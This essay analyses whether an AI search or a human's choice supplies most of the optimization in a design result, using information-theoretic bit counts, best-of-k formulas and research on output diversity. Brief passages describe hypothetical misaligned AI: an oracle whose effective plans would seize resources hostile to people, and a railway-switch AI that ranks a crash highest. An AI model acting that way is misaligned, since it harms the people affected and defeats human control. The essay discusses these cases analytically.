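# Where the optimization lies when an AI searches and a human chooses among its proposals

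## What is the argument that the AI does most of the optimizing?

In many design tasks, an AI system searches a very large set of possibilities and a person chooses one of the few results it returns. One argument holds that nearly all of the improvement in the result comes from the search, before the person chooses anything. By this argument, it is misleading to call such a team human-directed, as people often do to mean that the human's goals and judgment guide its results.

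An engineer, for example, needs a metal bracket to hold a pump to a wall, and enters the loads, the bolt positions and a weight limit into a program. The program scores about 8.6 billion candidate shapes and shows the engineer the best four. The engineer examines them on screen for a few minutes and picks the third. The program is the *generator*, the system that searches and produces the proposals. The engineer is the *selector*, the person who picks among them or rejects them.

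### Counting optimization in bits

To compare what the two contributed, one needs a unit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI, proposed one in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). His definition needs an ordering of outcomes from worse to better, and a measure of the space of possible outcomes, which for a finite set can be plain counting. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that came about, and divide by the number of all possible outcomes. The fraction tells how small a target the process hit, within how large a space. Yudkowsky then takes the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal, which gives *optimization power* in bits:

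optimization power = log2 (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

A *bit* of selection halves the set of possibilities. Reaching an outcome in the best half takes one bit, the best thousandth about ten, and the best millionth about twenty. Yudkowsky gives the example of randomly shuffling the letters in a book. Getting a play as good as Shakespeare's this way would take far more than a trillion shuffles, so it represents far more than forty bits.

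Bits of optimization can only be counted towards a particular goal, which ranks the possible outcomes. A bracket in the best billionth for stiffness may be mediocre for ease of cleaning. The count also depends on a *baseline*, the distribution of outcomes against which one measures. Yudkowsky's baseline is what would happen if no optimizing process were at work, but he notes that people often assume another one without noticing. For example, a solution that looks obvious to a human seems to count for little, even if a chimpanzee would hardly ever find it.

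Readers who commented on *Measuring Optimization Power* complained that the measure leaves out how many trials a search needed. One of them later made a useful distinction between power, which is how improbable the result is, and effort, which depends on how a particular searcher works. The argument about the bracket concerns power, so the electricity the program used and the minutes the engineer spent at the screen are irrelevant to it.

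For the bracket, the whole space is the 8.6 billion (2^33) possible shapes, and the baseline is a shape drawn from it at random. A random shape has a 1 in 2^31 chance of being among the best four, so narrowing the space to those four is worth 31 bits. The engineer then picks one of those four, which halves the set twice and adds at most 2 bits. The search therefore supplied about 94 percent of the 33 bits.

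If the engineer and the program ranked brackets by exactly the same standard, the program could have returned only the best one. The engineer's choice adds something only when the engineer cares about something the score leaves out, such as whether a spanner fits behind the flange. In that case, the engineer's two bits and the program's thirty-one measure optimization towards slightly different goals, so adding them is a simplification.

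### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The result is improbably good: a design drawn from the baseline would almost never match it.
2. Bits measure this improbability, and the bits of successive stages add up.
3. The generator's search supplied most of the bits.
4. The selector's pick supplied few, since choosing one of k equally likely options is worth at most log2 k bits.
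5. Whoever or whatever supplies most of the optimization directs the result. (This is the contested premise.)

It follows that the AI directs the result, and that "human-directed" is the wrong name for the team.

Few people would dispute that the result is improbably good, at least when the search was worth running. The claim about measurement is partly a matter of definition, though Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can calculate the exact figure for the vast majority of real problems. He offers the exact figure as a standard for rougher estimates to approach. Because the argument rests on a ratio of 31 to 2, those estimates can be quite rough without changing the conclusion.

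The two claims about shares get stronger as computers get faster. Each doubling of the search adds one bit to the generator's side. The engineer can add one bit only by comparing twice as many brackets, and people tire quickly. To match the program's 31 bits, the engineer would have to compare about two billion brackets, which at ten seconds each would take about 680 years of nonstop work.

Unlike the others, the last premise moves from a quantity to a claim about who is in charge. A substitution test supports it. If a die roll replaces the engineer, the bracket still comes from the best four of 8.6 billion shapes. If the engineer stays but chooses among four shapes drawn at random, the result is roughly the best of those four. On this test, the quality of the bracket depended on the search and hardly at all on the engineer.

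But the test measures what the quality depended on, which may not be the same as who set the direction. A taxi passenger who names one of a thousand addresses supplies about ten bits. The driver then makes hundreds of turns and corrections, any one of which could have spoiled the trip, but the passenger still chose the destination. A defender of the premise can reply that the engineer's pick from four proposals is more like choosing a parking space after the taxi has arrived. Which comparison fits depends on how much of the goal the engineer had fixed before the search began, which the bits of selection at the final step do not measure.

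### Who has come near to stating it

The argument seems to have no standard text. Parts of it appear separately, mostly in writing on AI safety and on AI-made images, and usually to support some other conclusion.

The claim that the AI's search does most of the optimizing appears most plainly in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased conversation with John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. The speakers imagine asking an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, for a plan to cure cancer. An optimistic researcher proposes to read the plans and throw away the bad ones. Wentworth answers that people picture a hundred plans of which perhaps half are reasonable, but the space of plans is exponentially large and most of them fail. He says the hard part "lives in the choosing of the plans". By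 the measure above, a reader who picks the best of a hundred plans supplies at most 6.6 bits of selection. If a working cure is rarer than about one plan in a hundred, the rest of the selection has to come from the oracle.

Wentworth's conclusion is about danger. He thinks that most plans strong enough to work would involve seizing resources in ways hostile to people. A commenter objected that one could replace "cure cancer" with "win a chess game against a grandmaster", and the reasoning would plainly fail because chess programs are harmless. This is a fair objection to the step from strong search to danger, but it doesn't change how much of the selecting the AI does. When a player picks one of a chess program's top three moves, the program has still done nearly all the selecting.

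For the smallness of the human share, the closest thing to a worked example comes from Gwern (2025), in *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, had made an illustration with the image generator Midjourney and asked how many bits the process had extracted from its user. The estimates are upper bounds:

| What the user supplied | Bits, at most |
|---|---|
| A text prompt of about eight words | 20 |
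| Five to ten rounds of picking the best of four images | 20 |
| More than 9,000 earlier ratings, which tune Midjourney to the user's taste | 13 |
| A style reference borrowed from another user | 9 |
| Repainting one patch of the image | 2.1 |
| A choice between two ways of enlarging it | 1 |

The total is about 65 bits. The usual blog illustration, which is the first image from a prompt of one to three words, gets fewer than ten. These numbers are rough, and the one for the ratings is the least certain. Gwern takes the logarithm of the number of ratings, but 9,000 choices between two images could in principle carry up to 9,000 bits, even if only a small fraction of them affects any one picture.

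An image file contains millions of bits, so a defender of the argument could cite the table as proof that the human did almost nothing. Gwern draws nearly the opposite conclusion, because most of the file is detail that nobody cares about and that tells a viewer nothing new, while the few dozen bits from the user make the picture worth looking at. Both sides can use the same count, but they disagree about which bits matter.

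In management research, Sen and Jakkaraju's *Modelling AI-Human Collaboration as a Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2025) simulated teams in which the AI optimizes over a space of solutions while the human "satisfices", or settles for something good enough. On tasks that split into separate modules, the AI typically took the human's place, though the two complemented each other when the AI's search was moderately broad. The simulation assumes that the AI does the optimizing, so it is better evidence of how researchers picture these teams than of where the optimizing lies.

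Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, made an argument similar to the contested premise that doesn't depend on AI. In *How Technology is Hijacking Your Mind* (2016), he argued that technology companies steer people by shaping the menus they choose from. When a phone shows its owner a list of notifications in the morning, for example, the list sets the options the owner will choose among. Unlike the bit count, Harris's version needs no arithmetic and gives people a way to escape the menu's influence, since those who look at it closely will more often notice that it lacks what they need. An engineer can likewise look at four brackets and reject them all.

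Raj Nandan Sharma, who writes about working with language models and values human judgment, has raised a similar worry. In a passage that *The system can generate options. It cannot supply ownership* quotes, Sharma warns that a strong form of the claim that "taste matters" quietly pushes people into a narrow role, in which the AI produces many outputs and the human picks one at the end. Sharma calls this passive selection and contrasts it with active shaping. On a strict reading of the scene, the bracket engineer only picks.

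### Invention as choice

The contrary intuition, that choosing is the essential part of creative work, is much older. The Marginalian's *French Polymath Henri Poincaré on How the Inventor's Mind Works, 1908* (2012) reprints a 1908 passage in which the French mathematician wrote, "To invent, I have said, is to choose". If that is right, the engineer who picks the third bracket is the inventor, and the program has only supplied the options.

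Poincaré partly took the remark back in the same sentence. The word "choose", he wrote, brings to mind a shopper who examines many samples one by one, but for real inventions there would be too many samples to examine in a lifetime. He thought that sterile combinations never reach the inventor's mind, and that the combinations that do are useful, or at least have some of the marks of useful ones. He compared the inventor to an examiner for a second degree, who questions only candidates who have passed an earlier examination.

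With this correction, Poincaré grants much of what the argument about AI needs. Most of the sifting happens before the conscious choice, which is made from a few options that are already good. Poincaré had no reason to give the inventor less credit for this, since both examinations took place in the same head. The engineer choosing among four brackets is also a second-degree examiner, but a program conducted the first examination. Poincaré's account therefore can't settle whether the person who makes the last choice directs the result when the earlier sifting happens somewhere else.

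Some recent writers keep the intuition but count choices instead of bits. *Choice Density* (2026), an essay on writing with AI, measures a piece's authenticity by how many choices a person made in producing it. Text pasted straight from a chatbot scores low, and so does an unrevised human first draft. By this standard, picking one of four options gives a person only a weak claim to authorship, which they can strengthen by making more choices, regardless of what share of the bits those choices supply.

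NicholasKees and janus (2023), in *Cyborgism*, go further and describe a kind of team in which the human is "the only one steering". Their example is Loom, an interface that grows text from a language model as a branching tree while the user prunes some branches and extends others. They argue that a single nudge does little, but nudges that all follow from one person's preferences add up to something significant. On this view, which rivals the contested premise, direction belongs to whoever's preferences coordinate the process, even if something else supplies most of the improbability.

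Their claim depends on the generator being a language model trained only to predict text, though. They regard such models as having no preferences that pull towards a goal, and they warned that further training on human feedback makes models more goal-directed. They contrast their proposal with a "genie", a system that takes over all agency from the human and optimizes on its own. A program that drives 8.6 billion shapes towards a score is closer to the genie than to Loom. NicholasKees and janus also see a significant risk that people will build systems that have a human in the loop but don't have the human as the source of agency, and they admit that nobody has a formal account of the difference.

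There are several objections to this argument. One is that the AI's and the human's shares of the optimization change with the baseline. Others are that small choices add up over many rounds, that a generator which has learned from people's past choices already contains human selection, and that designers and chemists do more than pick from a list of proposals. It can also be objected that the human set the goal, so the search amplifies the human's own selection, as the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby thought a machine could. Finally, the power to refuse all four brackets may matter far more than its size in bits suggests.

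## How many bits does a person supply by choosing one of k options?

The bracket engineer's 2 bits come from counting the brackets on the screen, which doesn't reflect how much better the chosen bracket was than the others. Two finer measures account for how the options rank, and their values for the engineer are both below 2 bits.

This comparison of the measures assumes that the generator draws k proposals independently from the same distribution, that no two are equally good, and that the selector always finds the best. People often miss the best one, so the figures below describe an ideal selector.

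### Three counts for the same choice

The *option count*, log2 k, is the number of yes-or-no answers an onlooker needs to learn which of k proposals the selector picked, if each is equally likely to be the best. An onlooker who can partly guess the pick needs fewer, so the figures in *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop* are upper bounds.

The *KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence* measures how far selection shifts the distribution of results. If the engineer chose a bracket thousands of times, good brackets would be more common among the chosen ones than in the generator's output. The divergence is the logarithm of the ratio between a bracket's probability after selection and its probability under the generator, averaged over the chosen brackets. It is also the average evidence that a chosen bracket gives an inspector that somebody selected it.

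For best-of-k selection the calculation is short. Give every proposal a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the generator's output that is worse. A single draw is equally likely to land at any rank, so its density is 1 everywhere. The best of k lands below u only if all k proposals do, which has probability u^k, so its density is k·u^(k−1), as Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) note in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*. The average logarithm of the ratio is then

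KL divergence = ln k + (k − 1) × (average of ln u) = ln k − (k − 1)/k

because ln u averages −1/k for the best of k proposals. Natural logarithms give the answer in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. For four proposals the divergence is 0.64 nats, or 0.92 bits.

This is less than half the option count because the best of four brackets isn't always very good: 32 percent of the time, all four miss the generator's top quarter. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) compares best-of-k selection with a procedure that does guarantee quality, in which the selector keeps drawing until a proposal passes a fixed threshold. If a share w of the generator's output passes, the divergence is exactly log2(1/w). An engineer who insists on a bracket from the top quarter therefore supplies 2 bits and looks at four brackets on average. That is more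 than twice the divergence of picking the best of four, for the same average number of looks, but the engineer has to know beforehand what a top-quarter bracket is like.

The remaining measure is the *gain in expected optimization power*. If the baseline is the generator's own output, a proposal at rank u has a power of log2(1/(1 − u)) bits, since a share 1 − u of the output is at least as good. Even a single unselected draw averages 1.44 bits, because some draws rank high by chance, so the selector should get credit only for the increase over that average.

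In nats, the power of a single draw follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, which is also a standard model for the life of a light bulb that doesn't age. Finding the power of the best of k proposals is then like finding how long the last of k bulbs burns. If the bulbs have a mean life of one year, the first failure comes after 1/k years on average, the next after a further 1/(k−1), and so on, until the last bulb burns alone for another year. The total is H_k = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/k. Taking away the 1 nat that a single draw would have had, and converting to bits, gives

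gain in expected optimization power = (H_k − 1)/ln 2

For four proposals, H_k is 2.08 and the gain is 1.56 bits. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) used the same reduction to exponential variables to derive the formula for the KL divergence.

| Proposals (k) | Option count, bits | KL divergence, bits | Gain in expected optimization power, bits |
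|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.92 | 1.56 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 2.02 | 2.78 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 5.22 | 6.04 |

The gain exceeds the divergence because a single result can contribute only a limited amount to the divergence, while optimization power has no such limit. Picking the best of k makes an outcome at most k times as likely, so no result adds more than log2 k bits to the divergence. A bracket in the generator's best thousandth has about ten bits of optimization power, even if it came from a list of four. For long lists, the divergence is about 1.44 bits below log2 k and the gain about 0.61 bits below it, so all three grow by about one bit each time the list doubles.

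The measures differ more when the selector isn't trying to find the best bracket. If a four-sided die makes the choice, an onlooker still needs 2 bits to learn the result, but the distribution of brackets doesn't change, so the divergence and the gain are both zero. A saboteur who always picks the worst of the four shifts the distribution by 0.92 bits, as the engineer does, but reduces optimization power by 1.08 bits. Only the gain in optimization power depends on whether the choice served the goal.

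A single choice supplies little information by any of these measures, though a fraction of a bit can be quite useful. Beirami and colleagues showed that the best of k proposals beats a fresh draw from the generator at most k/(k+1) of the time, and exactly that often when there are no ties. The best of four therefore wins 80 percent of such comparisons. Going from four proposals to a hundred raises this only to 99 percent and requires looking at 25 times as many.

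### Splitting the total between generator and selector

The KL divergence is convenient for dividing credit because it splits exactly into two parts. For any result, the ratio of its final probability to its baseline probability equals the ratio of final to generator multiplied by the ratio of generator to baseline. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and averaging over the final results gives

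KL(final from baseline) = KL(final from generator) + average of log2(generator probability ÷ baseline probability)

The first term on the right is the selector's part and the second is the generator's.

Suppose the space of brackets is now too large for the program to score every shape. It returns four designs drawn uniformly at random from the best 2^−40 of the space, roughly the best trillionth, and the engineer takes the best of the four by the same ranking. The program is 2^40 times as likely to produce each of these top designs as a random draw from the whole space, so it supplies exactly 40 bits. The engineer supplies 0.92 bits, about 2 percent of the total.

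The engineer's share is slightly larger by the other measures. It is 2 bits out of 42, or 5 percent, by the option count. The final design has about 43 bits of expected optimization power, of which the engineer's pick added 1.56, or nearly 4 percent. The choice of measure hardly affects the argument that the AI does most of the optimizing. Even an engineer who compared a hundred brackets would supply only 5.22 bits of divergence, about 12 percent of the new total.

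The number of bits the selector supplies doesn't depend on the baseline. A different baseline would change the 40 bits, and therefore the percentages, but the engineer would still supply 0.92 bits.

The generator's part can be negative, because it is an average over the designs that the selector chose, which may be quite unlike the generator's typical output. Suppose that an engineer wants a bracket that can be cast in one piece, and that half of all random designs can be, but only one in eight of the generator's. Picking from four proposals, the engineer gets a castable design 41 percent of the time. The engineer's part is then 0.376 bits and the generator's is minus 0.354, so the total is only about 0.02 bits. Almost all of the engineer's contribution went to offsetting the generator's bias against castable designs, and a design drawn at random would have been castable slightly more often.

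### When the formula overstates the selector's part

Much of the mathematics of best-of-k selection comes from work on language models, where developers draw several answers, score them automatically, and keep the highest-scoring one. Beirami and colleagues proved that ln k − (k − 1)/k is only an upper bound on the divergence when the generator has a finite number of possible outputs. Many papers in that field had treated it as the exact value.

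Their simplest counterexample is a generator with two equally likely outputs, like a fair coin, and a selector that prefers heads. With four flips, the selector gets heads 15 times out of 16, and the divergence is 0.66 bits, compared with 0.92 from the formula. With a hundred flips, the formula gives 5.22 bits, but the true divergence never exceeds 1 bit. Further flips add nothing once one has landed heads, and always getting heads only halves the possibilities.

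The formula's error depends on how often the generator repeats itself. Beirami and colleagues showed that if no output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2k(k − 1)δ nats. This error is negligible for four proposals from a generator whose most likely output comes up once in a million draws. But when k times the probability of the best output is much greater than 1, the error grows without limit as k increases. If all outputs are equally likely, the divergence levels off once k is about as large as the number of possible outputs. On a real language model, the formula was already loose at about 20 samples for prompts that leave little room for variety, such as a request for the capital of France.

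Mroueh extended the upper bound to generators with infinitely many possible outputs. He also showed when the formula is exact. Every output must have a different score, and the scores must be spread continuously, without gaps or lumps. Designing a bracket whose thickness and curves can take any value comes close to meeting these conditions, but choosing among a few standard sizes from a catalogue doesn't.

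Later work deals with selectors who favour better proposals but don't always choose the best. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) bounds the divergence for a selector whose chance of picking a proposal rises exponentially with its score. The bound depends on the number of proposals, the range of the scores and how strongly the selector responds to them, but not on how common good outputs are.

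*Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) gives a tighter upper limit on the divergence. The limit is the average, over many lists, of the logarithm of the number of proposals minus the entropy of the selector's choice probabilities, which measures how unpredictable the pick is. The true divergence never exceeds this average. If the selector typically chose among four proposals with probabilities of 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent, the limit would be about 0.64 bits.

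Phan and colleagues tested their result on a generator with eight possible outputs, changing only which outputs had high scores. The divergence was fairly small when the high scores went to outputs that were already likely, and much larger when they went to rare ones. A person with mild preferences therefore supplies very little selection if they like what the generator usually produces, and more if they like something unusual.

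### Options that are nearly the same

Near-duplicates have much the same effect as ties. The best four of 8.6 billion brackets may well be one shape with four slightly different corner radii. If the engineer doesn't care about the radius, the four are effectively one option. If they are instead two pairs of near-duplicates, the engineer has two distinct options, and counting them gives 1 bit instead of 2.

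One can estimate how many distinct options a list contains by sorting the options into kinds and taking the exponential of the entropy of their shares. Four kinds in equal shares give an effective number of 4, and the number falls towards 1 as one kind's share grows towards 100%. The Vendi Score applies the same idea without sorting. A separate model converts each option into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that options with similar meanings are close together. The similarities between all pairs of embeddings form a table, and the score is the exponential of the entropy of the table's eigenvalues, scaled to sum to one. It ranges from 1, when all the options are identical, to the number of options, when they have nothing in common.

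Four options whose pairwise similarity is 0.8 have a Vendi Score of about 1.8, so choosing among them supplies about 0.85 bits if the score is used as the number of options. Fifty such options have a score of only about 3.5. These figures are rough because the score depends on the embedding model. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) therefore uses the score only to compare systems under the same embedding model.

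A similarity of 0.8 is realistic for current language models. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity among the 50 responses was above 0.8. Different models also gave similar responses, so a person who collects proposals from several systems gets less variety than they might expect from the number of systems.

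However, the finding is weaker than it looks. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, pointed out that answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. When they compared answers that expressed different ideas, the typical similarity was still about 0.7. Answers with a high similarity score can therefore still give a person a choice between different ideas.

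They also had a language model label the ideas directly. Among 750 metaphors for time from 15 models, about 80 percent of the responses compared time to a river, and the rest included many rarer comparisons. Among the 617 responses that committed to one metaphor, 85 percent used a river, and the effective number of comparisons was 1.86. If a single generator produced comparisons at the same rates, four draws would all be rivers about half the time. A person whose only preference was to avoid rivers would supply about 0.43 bits by choosing from four draws, less than half of what the formula gives.

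Training that makes a language model more helpful seems to make its answers much less varied. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured this in successive versions of Olmo 3, an open model, by sampling 16 answers to each prompt on 15 kinds of task. The average Vendi Score, a measure of the effective number of distinct answers, was about 3.4 for the base model, which had learned only to predict text, and about 1.8 for the finished models. Choosing one of 16 answers nominally supplies 4 bits, but a score of 1.8 reduces that to roughly 0.8 bits. In creative writing the score fell from 6.9 to 2.6, and on school mathematics problems the finished models scored about 1.3.

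*Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) reports the same pattern in other models, with every base version scoring markedly higher than its instruction-trained counterpart. This is partly because preference training exaggerates majority tastes. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives the example of two synonyms that people would choose almost equally often, but the trained model would use one nearly all the time.

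Preference training isn't the only cause of lost diversity, or always the main one. Karouzos and colleagues found that in the Olmo versions built for step-by-step reasoning, learning to imitate answers from two other models removed 62 percent of the base model's diversity, and preference training then removed only another 4 percent. In the versions built for general instructions, which had learned from more varied examples, imitation removed 38 percent and preference training another 23 percent.

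Users can't easily restore the lost options when they choose. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a note on Gwern's website, explains that raising the "temperature", a setting that makes sampling more random, has little effect on such models, so drawing many samples and keeping the best works less well. Rewording the request helps somewhat. For example, Schaeffer and colleagues found that asking for startling imagery made responses more varied by embedding measures and reduced the share of the most common idea, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could have been chance.

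Losing some of this variety was an improvement, because wrong answers are often more varied than right ones. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 83 percent of the narrowing remained on a test of following precise instructions, but 38 percent remained on short programming problems. When training removes bad answers, the generator does the selection that a person would otherwise have done by rejecting them. Gwern estimates that discarding images with mangled hands takes about a quarter of a bit of selection, and thinks a better image model should save its users the trouble.

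The creative-writing results show both effects. The finished Olmo models' stories beat the base model's in more than 97 percent of comparisons judged by another language model, so a person who had to take the first draft would be much better off with a finished model. But a person choosing among 16 drafts would have the equivalent of two or three different stories from a finished model, compared with about seven from the base model.

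## Does the division of credit depend on the baseline?

The engineer's 0.92 bits of divergence are the same under any baseline, but the program's 40 bits depend on using shapes drawn at random from the whole space as the baseline. Nobody would have mounted a random shape on the wall, and other baselines are at least as natural.

### Four baselines for one bracket

Suppose an engineer working alone would produce designs spread evenly over the best 2^−30 of the space, roughly the best billionth. Last year's version of the program reached the best 2^−38, and this year's reaches the best 2^−40.

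| Baseline | Program's bits | Engineer's bits | Engineer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random shape | 40 | 0.92 | 2% |
| An engineer's own design | 10 | 0.92 | 8% |
| Last year's program | 2 | 0.92 | 31% |
| This program's unselected output | 0 | 0.92 | 100% |

All four rows are correct, and they describe the same bracket.

The last row favours the human by construction. Its baseline is the program's own output, so the program gets no credit and the human gets all of it, even for a choice barely better than random. The first row favours the program, because the program's figure there depends on how many bad designs the space contains. If the space also held 1,023 useless shapes for every one it holds now, such as brackets that don't touch the wall, the program would be credited with 10 more bits without returning a better design. One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* complained that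 the measure seems to depend mostly on the size of the problem space.

Yudkowsky gives a case with two sensible baselines. Building the chess computer Deep Blue was a one-time job for its programmers, and people who admire their work don't admire it again for every game the machine plays. But if we consider each game separately, Deep Blue has to find good moves afresh every time. A bracket program also allows both views. At a firm that has used it for years, its output is normal and the engineers' choices make one project differ from another, while at a firm that bought it last week, the program itself is a change from how the firm normally works.

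The baselines therefore suit different questions. To explain why the bracket is so light, the right baseline is what the firm would have made without the program. The firm could measure the difference by giving the same job to some engineers with the program and some without. To explain why the wall has the third bracket and not the second, the right baseline is the program's output.

Who directed the result is better tested by whether the wall would get a different bracket if the engineer's wishes changed and everything else stayed the same. Comparing the result with what would otherwise have happened shows how replaceable each party was. If a colleague would have picked the same bracket, the engineer added nothing by that standard, but may still have directed the result, just as a judge decides a case even when any other judge would have ruled the same way. A single pick from four options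 can convey at most 2 bits about the engineer's wishes, whatever the baseline. The number of bits is more informative here than the percentage, although it leaves out anything the engineer told the program beforehand.

### Whose ranking counts

The program supplies 40 bits when designs are ranked by strength per gram. Suppose instead that the pump hangs in a restaurant whose owner cares only about how the bracket looks, and that looks are unrelated to strength or weight. By the owner's ranking, the program's designs are no better than random ones, so the program supplies no bits. If the engineer chooses with the owner's taste in mind, the only bits are the engineer's 2, as measured by the option count.

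That example is extreme, because a restaurant owner also wants the pump to stay on the wall. Suppose instead that one random shape in 1,024 is strong and light enough, that one in four looks right, and that the engineer keeps asking for proposals until one looks right. The program then supplies 10 bits and the engineer 2, or 17 percent of the total. The other 30 bits from the program went into strength and lightness that the owner has no use for. The program's share reaches 95 percent or more only if every further gram saved matters to somebody.

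MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, found a similar effect with a different measure. They measure how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it acts at random. A mouse that heads towards the cheese 80 percent of the time scores 0.28 bits out of a maximum of 1. No system scores above zero for a goal it can't affect.

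In one experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a goal area on a small grid, and the researchers widened the area from one square to as many as four. As the goal became easier, more policies did well at it, so the best policies scored lower. They still scored high for a narrower goal that rewarded only the nearest squares, which is where they went. By the same reasoning, the bracket program looks strongly directed towards the lightest possible bracket and much less directed towards one that is light enough. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their measure depends heavily on which variables one chooses. If the set of possible goals is flexible enough, any system that behaves predictably gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does.

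*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines an optimizer as a function with three inputs: an amount of power, a target that ranks states of the world by assigning them values, and an initial probability distribution that serves as the baseline. With zero power, the optimizer returns the initial distribution. As power increases, it concentrates probability on the states with the highest values.

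They give the example of an AI that controls two switches at a railway junction, with four possible outcomes. The AI values three of them as people do, but it values the fourth, a crash, most. With enough power, it makes the crash almost certain. If the four outcomes were equally likely initially, the crash counts as 2 bits of optimization by the AI's ranking, because it is the best of four. By people's ranking it is the worst of four, which counts as 0 bits.

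### Objections to the measure

Even with an agreed baseline and ranking, bits may be the wrong unit. Stuart Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) objects that bits measure how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. An AI might find a solution that is ten thousand bits harder to reach than a human's but only slightly better, and Armstrong saw no reason to fear such an AI. One commenter replied that this is a virtue of the measure. If half of all solutions already achieve 99 percent of the possible value, another hundred bits can't add much value, and that limit comes from the problem rather than the AI.

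The reply is reasonable for measuring how capable a search is, but it doesn't help much with dividing credit, because there people usually care about the value of the result. The program's last 20 bits might save three grams, while the engineer's 2 bits determine whether anyone can reach the bolts with a spanner.

One commenter raised the complaint about effort here too, comparing the task of finding the number that completes a sum with the task of finding values that make a long logical formula true. If the tasks are set up so that random guessing succeeds equally often at both, solving either earns the same number of bits. But the sum takes one subtraction, and nobody knows an efficient general method for the formula. Another commenter pointed out that exhaustive search, which tries everything, would get the highest possible score. Armstrong answered that the score belongs to a whole system,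 including its hardware and the time it has. An exhaustive search that runs out of time achieves nothing and gets a low score.

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, put effort into the measure itself. Their *search efficiency* is

K = log10 (cost of a blind search ÷ cost of the agent's search)

so K = 3 means that the agent finds its goal a thousand times more cheaply than chance would. They applied it to amoebae that follow a chemical trail and flatworms that regrow their heads, and estimated that such organisms are between two hundred and a sextillion (10^21) times as efficient as a blind search.

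The program that scored all 8.6 billion shapes does poorly on this measure. A blind search that could recognise the best four shapes would need about 2.1 billion random draws, on average, to find one of them. The program scored four times as many shapes, so its K is −0.6. A program that found the same four after scoring a million shapes would have a K of 3.3. The engineer, who looks at all four brackets to find the best, has a K of about zero. If credit goes to efficient search, neither the exhaustive program nor the engineer earns any, and only the results can support the argument that the AI does most of the optimizing.

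This measure still depends on a baseline. Chis-Ciure and Levin write that K is "only as good as the null model", meaning that an unfairly handicapped blind search makes any agent look intelligent. They therefore require the blind search to face the same options, constraints and costs as the agent.

A measure could also count how much better one outcome is than another, not only which is better. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 comparison of rival measures that MacDermott co-wrote, tried this with utilities, which are numerical values for outcomes. Utilities have no natural zero or unit, so a good measure shouldn't change when someone adds the same constant to all of them or doubles them all.

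One candidate takes the amount by which the baseline's expected utility exceeds the utility of the worst outcome, and calculates the fraction of it that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. This passes the test about units, but adding a terrible outcome to the list, even one that could never happen, changes the scores of the outcomes that could happen. The worse the added outcome is, the closer those scores come to Yudkowsky's ordinary bits, and the less they reflect the differences in utility that the measure was meant to capture. Another candidate uses a method of John Wentworth's to convert utilities into probabilities and counts bits from there. But its bits are equivalent to the utilities, so it fails the test about units, because doubling the utilities doubles the bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* ends without a measure that satisfies its requirements.

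The difficulty has a mathematical cause. Suppose a measure should vary smoothly, not depend on the zero or unit chosen for utility, and be an average over the possible results. Suppose it should also be zero when expected utility stays the same and rise whenever expected utility rises. Then it can only be the gain in expected utility, in some unit, so anyone who wants a different measure has to give up at least one of these conditions.

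A choice that scores more of Yudkowsky's bits can have lower expected utility. If three equally likely designs would save a client 0, 30 or 40 euros, choosing the middle one counts as 0.58 bits. Tossing a coin between the worst and the best counts as 0.79 bits on average, even though it saves only 20 euros on average. A selector who gambles can therefore be credited with more bits than one whose choice saves the client more money on average.

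### When generator and selector interact

In the simplest case, the program and the engineer use the same ranking, and it doesn't matter whose contribution one counts first. Picking the best of four adds 1.56 bits of expected optimization power, whether the four are random shapes or the program's proposals. The order matters when one party's work changes how useful the other's is. Chis-Ciure and Levin likewise add up their K values only for stages of a search that are conditionally independent.

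Suppose a satisfactory bracket must be strong enough and leave room for a spanner. One random shape in 1,024 is strong enough, and half leave room, regardless of strength. The program's designs are all strong enough, but they are so compact that only one in eight leaves room. The engineer sees four designs and can check the room for a spanner but not the strength, so the engineer picks one with room if there is one. Removing the program means replacing its designs with random shapes, and removing the engineer means choosing one of the four designs at random.

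| Who takes part | Chance of a satisfactory bracket | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05% | 0 |
| Engineer only | 0.09% | 0.91 |
| Program only | 12.5% | 8 |
| Both | 41.4% | 9.73 |

Removing the engineer from the full team reduces the gain by 1.73 bits, and removing the program reduces it by 8.82. These losses add up to 10.55 bits, more than the team's total gain of 9.73. The engineer's check helps more when the program takes part, because the program's designs so often leave no room for the spanner. The check more than triples the chance of success with the program's designs, but less than doubles it with random shapes.

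The engineer's choice can also add less to the program's proposals than to random shapes. If the program returned four copies of one design, choosing among them would add nothing, but choosing among random shapes would still improve the result.

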